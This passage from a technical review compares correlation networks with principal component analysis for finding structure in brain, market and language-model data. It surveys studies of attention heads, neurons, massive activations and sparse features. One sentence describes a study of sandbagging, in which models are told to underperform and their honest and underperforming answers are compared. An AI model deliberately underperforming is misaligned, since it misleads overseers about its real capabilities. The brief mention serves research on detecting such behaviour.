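The null model that MacMahon and Garlaschelli propose includes both the common signal and noise. It sets the limit for noise with the Marchenko–Pastur law, a result in random matrix theory. With unlimited data, $N$ independent units would have a correlation matrix whose eigenvalues are all 1. With $M$ independent samples, the eigenvalues spread out between approximately

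$$\lambda_\pm = \left(1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{N}{M}}\right)^2.$$

For 1,000 units and 10,000 samples, the limits are 0.47 and 1.73. So an eigenvalue of 1.5 could come from noise, while one of 5 would indicate real correlation.

The method discards components with eigenvalues up to $\lambda_+$. If the first component has loadings of the same sign on every unit, the method treats it as the common signal, or global mode, and removes it too. What remains is

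$$R^{(g)} = \sum_{r:\;\lambda_+ < \lambda_r < \lambda_1} \lambda_r v_r v_r^\top.$$

A community-detection algorithm then searches for the division into communities with the largest sum of $R^{(g)}_{ij}$ over all pairs in the same community. This combination of PCA and community detection does not threshold any individual correlation.

MacMahon and Garlaschelli applied it to 2,500 days of returns for 445 large American companies. The noise limit was about 2, and the largest eigenvalue was about 175, or 39% of the total variance. Ordinary modularity put every company in one community. A null model that assumed independence did the same, because merging groups always raises the modularity score when correlations are positive and their expected value is zero. After filtering, the algorithm found five communities, which only partly matched the standard industry sectors.

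MacMahon and Garlaschelli also tested the method on simulated data with known communities. They generated 1,000 series, divided into eight communities of different sizes, by adding a community signal, a global signal and individual noise. The method recovered the communities almost perfectly, even when the global signal and the noise were both stronger than the community signal. The test was favourable because it used 50,000 independent time steps and every community had at least 35 series.

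Masuda and colleagues describe applying the filtered method to neurons in the biological clock of mice. It found two groups that thresholding and ordinary modularity failed to separate, one in the inner part of the region and one in the outer part. The groups match the anatomy, which is evidence from outside the correlation matrix. The stock market communities have only partial evidence of this kind. *Resolving non-neutrality across scales in a hyperdiverse tropical forest* (2026) uses the same noise limit on correlations between species and finds blocks that sampling noise had obscured.

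The filter can also help where a single threshold fails. In the twelve-unit example with a partly shared signal, no threshold separated all three blocks. Removing the first component leaves a correlation of 0.125 within B and within C and −0.125 between them, so the method separates B from C. But A has no remaining correlation with either, so the score is the same whether A is grouped alone or with B or C. The first component isn't global in this example either, since A has no loading on it.

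That result depends on a correction to the noise limit. The eigenvalues of a correlation matrix add up to $N$, so a large first eigenvalue makes the others smaller. Masuda and colleagues therefore multiply $\lambda_+$ by $1-\lambda_1/N$ when there is a global mode. For the American companies, this lowers the limit from about 2.0 to 1.2.

The filter can miss a very small group, because the group may not produce an eigenvalue above the noise. With $N = 1{,}000$ units and $M = 10{,}000$ samples, random matrix theory implies that a component stands out only if its true eigenvalue exceeds $1+\sqrt{N/M}$, or about 1.32. Two units that correlate at 0.3 with each other and not at all with the rest contribute an eigenvalue of 1.3, so the filter discards them. Yet their correlation is 30 standard errors from zero, and a threshold of 0.2 would keep it.

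Negative values in the filtered matrix are also easy to misread, because they show opposition only relative to the common signal. In the twelve-unit example with a common signal, the original correlation between blocks was 0.5, and subtracting the first component turned it into −0.104. MacMahon and Garlaschelli prove that the filtered correlations between two communities in the best division never add up to a positive number, because if they did, merging the communities would raise the score.

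MacMahon and Garlaschelli acknowledge that the first component may not be a pure common signal and that removing it can alter the rest of the structure. In a language model, the first component might separate code from prose, so an analyst should look at its loadings and the tokens on which it is high before treating it as a nuisance.

### Weights instead of a cut

The simplest alternative to a hard threshold is a weighted network, but using every correlation as a weight brings in many small errors. Suppose a unit belongs to a group of ten with internal correlations of 0.5, among 1,000 units measured on 100 independent samples. Its weights to the other nine members add up to about 4.5. Its correlations with the 990 unrelated units are pure noise, but their absolute values add up to about 79.

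Gene researchers reduce this problem with a soft threshold, which raises each absolute correlation to a power:

$$w_{ij} = |R_{ij}|^\beta.$$

With $\beta = 6$, correlations of 0.49 and 0.51 give similar weights of 0.014 and 0.018, while 0.95 gives 0.74. In the example above, the unit's total weight to its group falls to about 0.14 and its total weight to the unrelated units falls to 0.015, so the group now stands out. A group with internal correlations of 0.2 would still not stand out, because its total would be only 0.0006.

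The analyst still has to choose $\beta$. Users of WGCNA, the standard software for this method, often choose a value that makes the degrees roughly follow a power law. This criterion is doubtful because thresholded Gaussian noise can also produce degrees that resemble a power law.

Masuda and colleagues describe a WGCNA study that compared gene activity in people with and without schizophrenia. The modules found from the network contained much the same genes in both groups, but the "eigengenes" of two modules differed. An eigengene summarises a module by the first principal component of its genes. The hub gene of each module was also the largest contributor to its eigengene, so PCA identified the hub too.

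Statisticians use "soft threshold" for a different operation, which sets correlations below $\tau$ to zero and moves the others towards zero by $\tau$. This avoids a jump at the cut-off. An adaptive version sets each pair's threshold according to how noisy the estimate is, which would help with slow units. Both versions assume that most true correlations are zero or near zero.

### Trees and ranges of thresholds

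A maximal spanning tree needs no cut-off. The algorithm adds the strongest correlations one at a time, skipping any link that would close a loop, until all the units are connected. A tree of 1,000 units therefore has 999 links. Because the tree includes every unit, a group with weak internal correlations does not disappear.

For the twelve units with a partly shared signal, the tree has six links of 0.8 within B and C, one link of 0.6 between them, three links of 0.5 within A, and one link of 0 that connects A to the rest. Each block forms a branch of the tree. But a cut-off high enough to separate B from C also breaks up A, so, as with the thresholded network, no single cut-off recovers all three groups.

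Trees also make some network measures uninformative. A tree has no triangles, so its clustering coefficient is zero whatever the data. Its modularity is usually high, and the formula that Guimerà and colleagues use for trees gives 0.94 for 1,000 nodes. A planar maximally filtered graph keeps more information because it allows loops, as long as the graph can still be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links. For 1,000 units, it has 2,994 links. There is no obvious reason for a model's units to meet this constraint.

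*A Percolation-based Thresholding Method with Applications in Functional Connectivity Analysis* (Zamani Esfahlani and Sayama, 2017) chooses the highest threshold that keeps the network as connected as it was before thresholding. According to the paper, its step-by-step search may be too slow for very large networks, but for a connected network the same threshold is the weight of the weakest link in the maximal spanning tree. The larger problem is that one isolated unit can determine the threshold for the whole graph. In the example above, the method would lower the threshold to 0 and link every pair.

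Reporting results over a range of thresholds shows how much the results depend on the threshold. Masuda and colleagues cite a study of children with attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder that tested thresholds from 0.05 to 0.5. The children's brain networks were somewhat less small-world than those of healthy children over much of that range, but the difference was statistically significant for only one measure and over only part of the range, so results from a single threshold could have suggested either a clear effect or none.

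Persistent homology makes this type of comparison systematic. It records the thresholds at which each separate group or loop appears and disappears, and treats features that last over a wider range of thresholds as more robust. But an artefact can be robust too, as the false bridge between P and S was. Varying the threshold tests whether a feature depends on the cut-off, but it cannot detect a shared input or an indirect correlation.

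### Partial correlations and the graphical lasso

Partial correlation addresses indirect links. It measures the correlation between two units after removing the part that the other units predict linearly. If $\Omega$ is the inverse of the correlation matrix, the partial correlation is

$$P_{ij} = -\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\Omega_{jj}}}.$$

This emphasises the opposite end of the spectrum from PCA, because

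$$\Omega = \sum_{r=1}^{N}\frac{1}{\lambda_r}v_r v_r^\top.$$

The components with the smallest eigenvalues, which PCA discards first, contribute most to the precision matrix $\Omega$. A partial correlation network can therefore look very different from the leading components, but Masuda and colleagues warn that noise strongly affects the smallest eigenvalues.

Partial correlations also need more data. They exist only if there are at least as many samples as units. After a transformation that makes their errors roughly normal, their standard error is about $1/\sqrt{M-N-1}$. With 1,000 units and 1,100 samples, the standard error is about 0.10, compared with 0.03 for ordinary correlations.

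Partial correlation can also hide modules. If ten units all correlate with one another at 0.9, the partial correlation between any two is only 0.11, because the other eight predict most of what the two share. In a group of 100 such units, it is 0.01. If a model represents the same information in many units, a strong module could therefore almost vanish from the partial correlation network.

A nonzero partial correlation does not prove a direct connection either. If a later unit adds up two independent earlier ones, removing its effect creates a negative correlation between them. A worse problem occurs when some units are exact sums of others, because the correlation matrix then has no inverse. This can happen if an analysis includes both the residual stream and everything the layers add to it.

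The graphical lasso estimates $\Omega$ with a penalty that pushes weak entries to zero. It minimises

$$-\log\det\Omega + \operatorname{tr}(R\Omega) + \kappa\sum_{i,j}|\Omega_{ij}|.$$

The first two terms measure how well $\Omega$ fits the data. The penalty makes the calculation possible even with fewer samples than units, and a larger $\kappa$ gives fewer links. But the method assumes Gaussian data and few direct relationships, and the choice of $\kappa$ is arbitrary, like the choice of threshold. An extension allows a separate smooth transformation of each unit, but this cannot make a unit Gaussian if its activation is exactly zero on most tokens.

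Masuda and colleagues also use partial correlation to measure clustering without building a graph. For unit $i$, their coefficient is

$$C_i = \frac{\sum_{j<l}|R_{ij}R_{il}R_{jl|i}|}{\sum_{j<l}|R_{ij}R_{il}|},$$

where $R_{jl|i}$ is the correlation between $j$ and $l$ after removing the effect of $i$ alone. This discounts the triangles that transitivity creates. In brain scans divided into 30 regions, the coefficient fell with age more clearly than conventional clustering coefficients did.

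### Language-model scale and correlated tokens

Simpson, Bowman and Laurienti (2013), in *Analyzing complex functional brain networks*, considered weighted analysis practical only up to about 1,000 nodes. Computers are faster now, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of units. One layer of Qwen2.5-14B has 5,120 coordinates and therefore 13 million pairs, which is manageable. A dictionary of 100,000 sparse features has 5 billion pairs, and storing their correlations at four bytes each takes 20 gigabytes.

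A hard threshold with a density of 1% reduces those 5 billion pairs to 50 million links, which is one practical reason to use it. Inverting the full matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of units, so it takes a million times as long for 100,000 units as for 1,000. The noise filter takes less time if an analyst computes only the components above the noise limit. Null models multiply the amount of computation, because each randomised data set needs its own correlation matrix and community search.

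Similarity between neighbouring tokens also raises the noise limit. Suppose 1,000 otherwise unrelated units each have a correlation of 0.9 between one token and the next, fading geometrically with distance. 10,000 tokens are then equivalent to about 1,050 independent ones, by the earlier formula for slow series. The largest noise eigenvalue rises from 1.73 to about 4.5, so an analyst using the standard formula would mistake many noise components for structure.

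Taking one random token from each of 10,000 documents would largely avoid this. If the analysis depends on token order, the noise limit can be estimated from rotated or permuted data instead. Neither approach helps when each matrix comes from a single short sequence, as in Zheng and colleagues' work. With 5,120 units and at most 1,024 tokens, ordinary partial correlations are undefined, and MacMahon and Garlaschelli's filter does not apply because it requires more samples than units.

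### A procedure for testing a community

The following procedure combines these checks.

1. Divide the documents into two halves. Search for communities in the first half, using several random orders for the Louvain algorithm, and keep the groups whose members consistently stay together.
2. Repeat the search over a range of link densities and on the filtered correlation matrix. A real group with weak internal correlations may disappear at high cut-offs, so it need not appear at every density, but it should not depend on one narrow range.
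3. In the second half, subtract the common signal if there is one. Then compare the average correlation inside the group with the average correlation between its members and other units. The group's membership must stay fixed at this stage.
4. Create null data by subtracting the common signal from the activations, permuting whole sequences separately for each unit, and adding the signal back. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on each null data set and record the best result from any community. If the real group beats all of 99 null data sets, the chance of this happening under the null model is about 1%.
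5. Apply k-means or varimax to the loadings on the components above the noise limit. If this finds the same group, the group may well be real, but the network has not revealed anything that PCA would miss.

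## Networks of neurons and attention heads

Nobody appears to have repeated the climate comparison on a language model's neurons or attention heads. Researchers have built networks from both, but usually to find communities or predict the model's performance.

Two studies use attention heads as their units. Li and colleagues correlate how strongly heads act on each token. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares models that answer honestly with the same models told to underperform. Zheng and colleagues instead correlate the coordinates of the hidden state.

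The other studies don't correlate activations. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) links feed-forward neurons that often influence the same predictions. *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts neurons and texts into matching groups. *Inner Information Analysis Algorithm for Deep Neural Network Based on Community* (Lan, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) presents InnerSightNet and applies it to small image classifiers rather than language models.

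| Study | Units | Input | Links | Hard threshold | Null model or control | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | heads | 49,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile | correlated output lengths | no | shuffled labels, random weights | no |
| Niyigaba and colleagues | heads | 400 exam questions | shared variation in output vectors | strongest 25% of pairs | reworded prompt | SVD within each head only |
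| Zheng and colleagues | hidden-state coordinates | about 10,000 web texts per model | correlations | in some tests | none for the graph | no |
| Shilov and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | 10 million prompts | joint influence on predictions | yes | chance co-occurrence | no |
| Yu and colleagues | feed-forward neurons | instructions of several types | none | no | none | only to prepare rival methods |
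| Lan and colleagues | neurons and image filters | digits, photos of cats and dogs | weights or similar outputs | yes | none | no |

The six papers show what thresholded correlation networks can detect and which features of a transformer would affect a comparison with principal components, but none of them compares the two methods on the same activations.

### Communities of attention heads

Li and colleagues aimed to describe how a model's attention heads are organised before choosing any task to study. They define the activity of head $i$ at token $t$, written $x_i(t)$, as the length of the vector the head adds to the residual stream.

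Their main version first removes a signal that all the heads may share. It fits each head's activity to the length of the residual stream, $r(t)$, and keeps the remainder:

$$\tilde{x}_i(t) = x_i(t) - a_i - b_i\,r(t).$$

The correlation between two remainders is a partial correlation, but it removes only one measured signal, not the influence of every other unit.

The positive correlations then become link weights, without a hard threshold, and the Louvain algorithm searches for communities. A resolution parameter $\gamma$ multiplies the null-model term in the modularity formula, so larger values give smaller communities. Li and colleagues tried 16 values from 0.5 to 2 and kept the division with the highest modularity. They presumably compared the divisions using ordinary modularity, where $\gamma = 1$. If they had scored each division with its own $\gamma$, the smallest $\gamma$ would always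 have given the highest score, because raising $\gamma$ lowers the score of every division. At $\gamma = 0.5$, a single community of all the heads would have scored 0.5, but the modularity reported for GPT-2 Small is 0.176.

**Query groups in Llama.** An attention head compares a query with the key of each earlier token to determine which tokens' values to mix. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 32 heads in each layer form eight groups of four, and the heads in a group share keys and values. Li and colleagues predicted, before collecting the data, that heads in the same group would behave alike. The average absolute correlation between heads was 0.360 within groups and 0.176 between groups in the same layer.

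To test whether Louvain had found these groups, they used a measure called purity. For each group, it finds the community that contains the most members, and then it counts the share of all heads that are in their group's main community:

$$\text{Purity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{y}\max_{c}\, n_{yc},$$

where $n$ is the number of labelled heads and $n_{yc}$ is the number with label $y$ in community $c$. A group with three of its four heads in one community contributes 75%.

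The purity was 79.5%, against 68.5% when the group labels were shuffled within each layer. Chance purity is this high because the groups are small. If every layer's heads were split evenly between two communities, random groups of four would have a purity of about 68%. The observed purity is therefore about a third of the way from chance to a perfect match.

Shuffling within layers was sensible because it rules out depth as the explanation. The result is still weak evidence of what the model learned, because the architecture makes heads in a group mix the same values, which gives them a common source. Running a Llama model with random weights would show how much of the agreement exists before training, but Li and colleagues report such a control only for GPT-2 Small.

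The second test used GPT-2 Small, which has 144 attention heads, and a circuit that Wang and colleagues published in 2023. The circuit performs indirect object identification, which means completing sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went out, Tom gave the keys to" with the name that appeared only once. Wang and colleagues assigned 26 heads to seven roles by intervening on the model, whereas Li and colleagues used correlations over 100,000 tokens of ordinary text.

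Purity alone would be a poor measure of agreement here, because a single community containing every head would score 100%. Li and colleagues therefore also computed normalised mutual information (NMI):

$$\text{NMI} = \frac{2\,I(C;Y)}{H(C)+H(Y)}.$$

The entropy $H(Y)$ measures the uncertainty about a random head's role, and $H(C)$ measures the uncertainty about its community. The mutual information $I(C;Y)$ is how much knowing the community reduces the uncertainty about the role. NMI is 1 if communities and roles match exactly, and 0 if they are unrelated or if all the heads are in one community. With only 26 heads and seven roles, some agreement will occur by coincidence, so the NMI expected by chance is above 0.

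| | NMI | Purity |
|---|---|---|
| Output lengths | 0.41 | 0.85 |
| Output lengths, residual-stream length removed | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Same communities, shuffled roles | about 0.17 | about 0.66 |
| GPT-2 Small with random weights | 0.05 | 0.70 |

Shuffling the roles gives the chance level for the trained model's communities, and running the same procedure on random weights shows what it finds before training. The trained model scored significantly above chance on both measures.

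But depth could explain much of this match. The roles in the circuit are almost sorted by layer. The heads that detect repeated words are in layers 0 and 3, the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, and all three kinds of name-mover head are in layers 9 to 11. Dividing the 12 layers into three blocks of four, without using the activations, gives a purity of 0.88 and an NMI of 0.57 against the same labels, both higher than the scores for the correlation communities.

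The permutation test cannot rule this out, because it shuffles roles across layers. The model with random weights cannot rule it out either, because its network has almost no community structure of any kind (a modularity of 0.008). Shuffling roles only among heads at similar depths would be a better test, though few such shuffles are possible with 26 heads.

**Links and weights.** A transformer's weights are known, so an analyst can check whether correlated heads are also strongly connected. Li and colleagues measured how strongly each head's output feeds into the matrices that later heads use to read their input. Across all pairs of heads, the correlation between this connection strength and the activity correlation was −0.03 in GPT-2 Small and 0.00 in Pythia-160M, though it reached 0.20 in the middle and late layers of GPT-2 Small and 0.40 in the early layers of Pythia-160M. Because the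 overall agreement is so weak, a path through a correlation network of heads is a poor guide to how information moves through the model.

PCA would be easy to add to this work because the correlation matrices have only 144 or 1,024 rows. Running k-means on the loadings of the leading components would produce groups that could be scored with the same purity and NMI metrics.

### Shared input from the residual stream

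All the heads in a layer read the same vector. At layer $\ell$, the residual stream is

$$h_\ell(t) = h_0(t) + \sum_{k<\ell} u_k(t),$$

where $h_0(t)$ represents the token itself and $u_k(t)$ is everything that layer $k$ added. Heads in different layers read different sums, but the sums have many terms in common.

Attention heads in the same layer compute in parallel and cannot affect one another, so any genuine correlation between them must come from a shared input. Li and colleagues consider this shared-input effect the dominant artefact in their setting, and they found strong correlations within layers in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M.

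Removing the residual stream's length is only a partial remedy. These models normalise the stream before each layer reads it, so the heads do not respond directly to its length. Li and colleagues' formula also uses the stream at layer 0, before any head has written to it. The length can still track the shared content indirectly, but it is a single number, and the heads may share many signals.

Suppose a shared signal gives two heads a correlation of $c$, and the measured length correlates at $\rho$ with that signal. After the length is removed, the heads' correlation is

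$$\frac{c\,(1-\rho^2)}{1-c\,\rho^2}.$$

If $c$ is 0.5 and $\rho$ is 0.7, the correlation falls only to 0.34, so a network with a cut-off of 0.3 would still link the two heads.

PCA would estimate the shared signal from the heads themselves. The first component gives each head its own loading, and later components can capture further signals. An analyst could subtract the first component and search for communities in what remains, as in MacMahon and Garlaschelli's filter. This would show whether the query groups in Llama remain after a stronger common signal is removed.

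Removing all shared input would be a mistake, though. The query groups are detectable because their members share keys and values. Heads that respond to the same content may form a useful group even if none affects another, as long as readers don't interpret the links as communication.

### A hard threshold on heads

Niyigaba and colleagues keep more information about each head. They record its whole output vector at the last token of each of 400 questions, which gives one table per head. SVD reduces each table to its $K$ leading directions. For any two heads, canonical correlation analysis then finds the weighted sum of one head's directions that correlates most strongly with a weighted sum of the other's, and repeats this for further, uncorrelated sums. The strength of the link combines the resulting correlations $\rho_1,\dots,\rho_K$:

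$$s_{ij} = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_{r=1}^{K}\log\left(1-\rho_r^2\right).$$

Unlike output lengths, this measure can distinguish two heads that write unrelated content at the same moments from two whose content varies together. With only 400 questions, the correlations will be inflated. If $K$ were 20, even two unrelated heads would typically have a largest canonical correlation of about 0.44. Ranking the pairs reduces this problem because the inflation affects all pairs similarly.

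The hard threshold keeps the strongest 25% of pairs, a density that Niyigaba and colleagues took from the middle of the range used in brain studies. It left 9.4% of the heads in Mistral-24B without any links, 9.2% in GPT-OSS-20B, 3.1% in Qwen3-32B and 2.8% in Llama-3.3-70B. A random graph of this size and density would have almost no isolated nodes. The threshold isolated heads whose strongest relations were weak compared with those across the whole model, as it did with block A in the twelve-unit example.

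In the thresholded graph, Louvain would have put every isolated head in its own community. To avoid this, Niyigaba and colleagues found the communities in a second graph, which links each head to its most similar heads however weak the similarity. Their network analysis therefore depends on similarities that the threshold had discarded. They used the thresholded graph only to count links within the communities.

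SVD summarises each head separately, so it is not an alternative analysis here. A comparison with PCA would need components that span many heads, perhaps computed from the table of link strengths.

### Predicting performance from correlations

Zheng and colleagues asked whether the correlations between hidden-state coordinates predict how well a model handles a text. They measured performance by perplexity, which is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that come next. For each text, they computed one correlation matrix from a single layer. They trained a small model, called a probe, to predict perplexity from the matrix entries, and a second probe to predict it from the activations. They trained both probes on 80% of the texts and tested them on the rest.

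| Share of variation in perplexity explained ($R^2$) | GPT-2 | Pythia-160M | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations, linear probe | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Correlations, linear probe | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Correlations, nonlinear probe | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

A nonlinear probe on activations did no better than about 0.43. Predictions from correlations were best in the middle layers. Correlations also did better at predicting the year of an artwork or the location of a place from a text about it, though by smaller margins.

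Zheng and colleagues conclude that a model's "topology" holds much more information about its performance than its activations do. But their comparison does not isolate topology. In the tests on artworks and places, the activation probe received only each coordinate's average over the text, which does not show how much coordinates vary or whether they vary together. A correlation matrix for GPT-2, by contrast, covers 294,528 distinct pairs of coordinates. Any statistic that describes variation within the text, including the principal components of the activations, could give the same advantage.

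Text length could also contribute. Chance correlations are larger in shorter texts, so a probe could estimate length from the general size of the weak correlations. Length helps predict perplexity, because later tokens have more context and are usually easier to predict. Using texts of equal length would remove this possibility.

When Zheng and colleagues removed the weakest links, predictions barely changed until 90% were gone. With only 1% of the links left, $R^2$ was above 0.6, higher than for the activation probes. They then used thresholded graphs for models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the best $R^2$ exceeded 0.91.

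So the strong correlations are enough to predict much of the variation in perplexity. It is unknown whether they predict it better than a few principal components do. For GPT-2, keeping 1% of the links leaves about 2,945 correlations, and four components have 3,072 loadings, so training probes on each would compare the two summaries at nearly equal size.

Zheng and colleagues also looked for hubs in Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. They averaged the correlation matrices over all the texts and picked the 50 coordinates with the highest degree. Nearly 40 of these were hubs in every individual graph. The averages for any two exam subjects had a correlation above 0.9. Zheng and colleagues compare this stable pattern to the brain's intrinsic network, but they did not look for communities or measure small-world structure. A few very large activations could produce the same stability.

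### A few very large activations

In many transformers, a few hidden-state coordinates are hundreds or thousands of times the typical size. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes these massive activations as concentrated at one token position and nearly the same for every input. They help create attention sinks, tokens that attract attention from many heads, and removing the activations can harm the model.

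Massive activations can dominate PCA on the covariance matrix. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured the share of middle-layer variance along the first principal component. It was 99.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B, 97% in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, 93% in Pythia-160M, and 78% and 70% in the two Gemma-2 models.

An analyst who keeps enough components to explain 95% of the variance would keep only one for GPT-2. A pattern that accounts for a tenth of the remaining variance would explain 0.3% of the total and look like noise. If a correlation network then found that pattern, it would be because correlation removes differences in scale between units, as in the earlier example with three units.

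The problem depends heavily on the layer and on which tokens the analyst includes. In Pythia-1.4B, the first component explains 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at the final layer. Leaving out the first token of each sequence reduces the first component's share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97% to 3%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share is still 99.7% without the first token, so its massive activations must also occur at later tokens.

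Other measurements vary just as much. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, while other models needed hundreds. *Latent Performance Profiling of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the largest single coordinate held about 9% of the variance on average, and at most 17%. A component can combine several coordinates, so these figures are not directly comparable with those of Delisle and Tan, but they suggest that a single component does not always dominate.

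Using the correlation matrix solves only part of the problem, because a single extreme token can still determine the correlations. Suppose two coordinates are independent, each with a variance of 1, except that both take the value $a$ on one of $M$ tokens. Their correlation is then approximately

$$R_{ij} \approx \frac{a^2/M}{1+a^2/M}.$$

With 500 tokens and $a = 100$, the correlation is 0.95, although the coordinates are unrelated on the other 499 tokens. With $a = 10$, it is 0.17.

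This could explain the stable hubs. Zheng and colleagues' formula includes the first token, and *Model Internal Sleuthing* reports activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, one of the two models in which Zheng and colleagues found the hubs. Coordinates with extreme values on the same token would correlate strongly whatever the text was about. Recomputing the graphs from ranks, or without the extreme tokens, would test this.

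Such tokens would also distort PCA on the same correlation matrix. *Latent Performance Profiling* reduces the problem by limiting the five coordinates with the highest variance to within three standard deviations of their means. Delisle and Tan instead subtract the first component, analyse the rest, and add the component back before the model continues. Either step would make a comparison more informative if applied before computing both the graph and the components.

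### When the choice of coordinates is arbitrary

A graph of hidden-state coordinates has a further problem, because the model may have no reason to prefer those coordinates. In many transformers, one could rotate the hidden state and adjust the weights to match, and the model would produce exactly the same output. If $Q$ is the rotation, the covariance matrix becomes

$$S' = Q S Q^\top.$$

It has the same eigenvalues as before. The principal components rotate with the hidden state, and their values on each token do not change.

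Rotating the coordinates can change the graph completely. For example, rotating two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 4 and 1 by 45 degrees gives two coordinates that each have a variance of 2.5, with a correlation of 0.6 between them. A network with a cut-off of 0.5 has no link before the rotation and one link after it, while the covariance eigenvalues remain 4 and 1.

Conversely, rotating a hidden state with any number of coordinates so that its axes are the principal components makes every correlation between coordinates zero. The graph then has no links at any positive threshold, although the rotation doesn't change the information in the model or its activations.

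PCA has this advantage only when it is run on the covariance matrix. The correlation matrix divides each coordinate by its standard deviation, so its eigenvalues change when the axes do. In the two-coordinate example, they go from 1 and 1 to 1.6 and 0.4. The advice to give both methods the same correlation matrix makes sense for units with an identity of their own, but for hidden-state coordinates it leaves both methods dependent on the axes.

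In practice, trained models do not treat all directions alike. If they did, massive activations would be unlikely to line up with a few individual coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* cites work by Park and colleagues, who trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters using an algorithm chosen to avoid favouring particular coordinates, instead of the standard algorithm, Adam. The model did not develop the usual outliers. So the coordinates of an ordinary model may carry a real pattern, but at least part of it reflects the training algorithm rather than how the model processes language.

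One could test whether the graphs of Zheng and colleagues depend on the choice of coordinates by applying the same random rotation to every text's hidden states and retraining the probes. A linear probe on the full covariance matrix can make the same predictions in any basis, because each entry of $S$ is a weighted sum of entries of $S'$. If a probe on the thresholded graphs predicted perplexity equally well after the rotation, the links between individual coordinates would not explain its predictions. If it predicted much worse, the original coordinates would have some special role.

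Attention heads don't have this problem, because each head has its own attention pattern and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the length of a head's output vector. The network that Li and colleagues built would therefore stay the same. Feed-forward neurons are also distinct units, because the model applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. Rotating them would change what the model computes.

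### Grouping feed-forward neurons

Shilov and colleagues use this in Llama-3.1-8B. For each prompt, they estimate each feed-forward neuron's influence on the predicted next token by multiplying its activation by the gradient, which measures how sensitive the prediction is to that activation. They keep the top five neurons in each layer. They link two neurons if both appear together in at least five prompts and this count is at least eight standard deviations above the count expected from their individual frequencies.

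The second condition prevents neurons that are often influential from becoming hubs for that reason alone. Leiden, an improved version of Louvain, then searches for communities at six resolutions. It finds thousands, many of which have a recognisable function, such as choosing words that start with a vowel after "an". The evidence for these functions comes mainly from ablation. These results support using individual neurons as units, but not linking them by correlation. A correlation network would link two neurons that rise and fall together even if they do not affect the same predictions.

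InnerSightNet also uses alternatives to correlated activations. For a network that recognises handwritten digits, Lan and colleagues threshold the weights between neighbouring layers and build separate graphs for positive and negative weights, which preserves the difference between excitation and inhibition. For a network that distinguishes cats from dogs, they use the similarity between filters' outputs instead of the weights.

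Each community is a group of neurons in the same layer with similar connections to the layers before and after. The communities don't have dense internal links, because neurons in the same layer have no weights between them. The algorithm tries between 1 and 20 communities per layer and keeps the number with the best score. In the digit network, it chose 14, 15 and 10 communities for layers of 128, 64 and 32 neurons. Without a null model, there is no way to tell whether a layer with random weights would have divided just as well.

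Yu and colleagues do not use a network at all. For three sizes of Qwen2.5, they build a table of how far each neuron's activation departs from its average on each text, ignoring the sign. They then divide both the neurons and the texts into $K$ groups and pair the groups up. The algorithm searches for the division that maximises

$$\mathcal{L} = \xi \cdot \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} 1/(|U_k||S_k|)},$$

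where $\xi$ is the average activity of neurons on their own group's texts, and $|U_k|$ and $|S_k|$ are the numbers of neurons and texts in group $k$. The second factor penalises very small groups. Starting from an ordinary clustering, the algorithm moves one neuron or text at a time until no move helps.

The groups correspond to recognisable subjects such as programming, mathematics and writing. But the algorithm assigns every neuron to exactly one group, and it would also divide random data into groups. Yu and colleagues also report that related groups are close together on a map of the neurons. Since neurons have no positions in the model, this arrangement must come from the method used to draw the map.

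Of all the results, their tests of rival methods come closest to comparing PCA with a network. They used PCA to compress each neuron's activity across the texts, then grouped the neurons in several ways. K-means works on the compressed activity directly, while spectral clustering first builds a graph of similar neurons. To score a set of groups, they averaged each group's activity on every text and used a linear classifier to predict the text's category from those averages.

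K-means beat spectral clustering in 11 of 12 comparisons across model sizes and numbers of groups. With 15 groups in the largest model, the classifier was right 79.1% of the time using k-means groups, 71.3% using spectral groups, and 82.4% using Yu and colleagues' method. This is weak evidence against the network view. Yu and colleagues simplified the data further for some of the slower methods, and the classifier's accuracy measures only how well the groups distinguish categories of text. They also did not test random groups, so we can't tell how much of the accuracy comes from averaging many neurons.

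## Networks of sparse features

A model's architecture determines its neurons and attention heads, but a sparse autoencoder learns its features from the activations and can learn many more features than the layer has dimensions. A graph of features can therefore show groups that PCA on the layer's activations cannot separate. But PCA can also be run on the features, so this advantage may come from the features rather than from the graph.

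### More features than dimensions

Superposition means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied it with small networks that compress $n$ artificial features into a smaller number $m$ of values and then try to rebuild them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b).$$

Each column of $W$ is the direction that stores one feature, and the ReLU sets negative values to zero. Without the ReLU, the best network stores the $m$ most important features and drops the rest, much as PCA would keep the leading components. With the ReLU, the number of features stored depends on how often the features are active. Given five features and two dimensions, the network represented only two features if all five were usually active. If they were rarely active, it represented all five, as directions pointing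 to the corners of a pentagon.

These directions are not perpendicular, so whenever one feature is active, some of the others look slightly active too. The bias $b$ and the ReLU can remove small amounts of this interference, and the interference does little harm when few features are active at once.

PCA on the two stored values returns at most two directions, because its components must be perpendicular. If the five features are independent and equally variable, the two eigenvalues are equal, so the components can point anywhere and need not match any feature.

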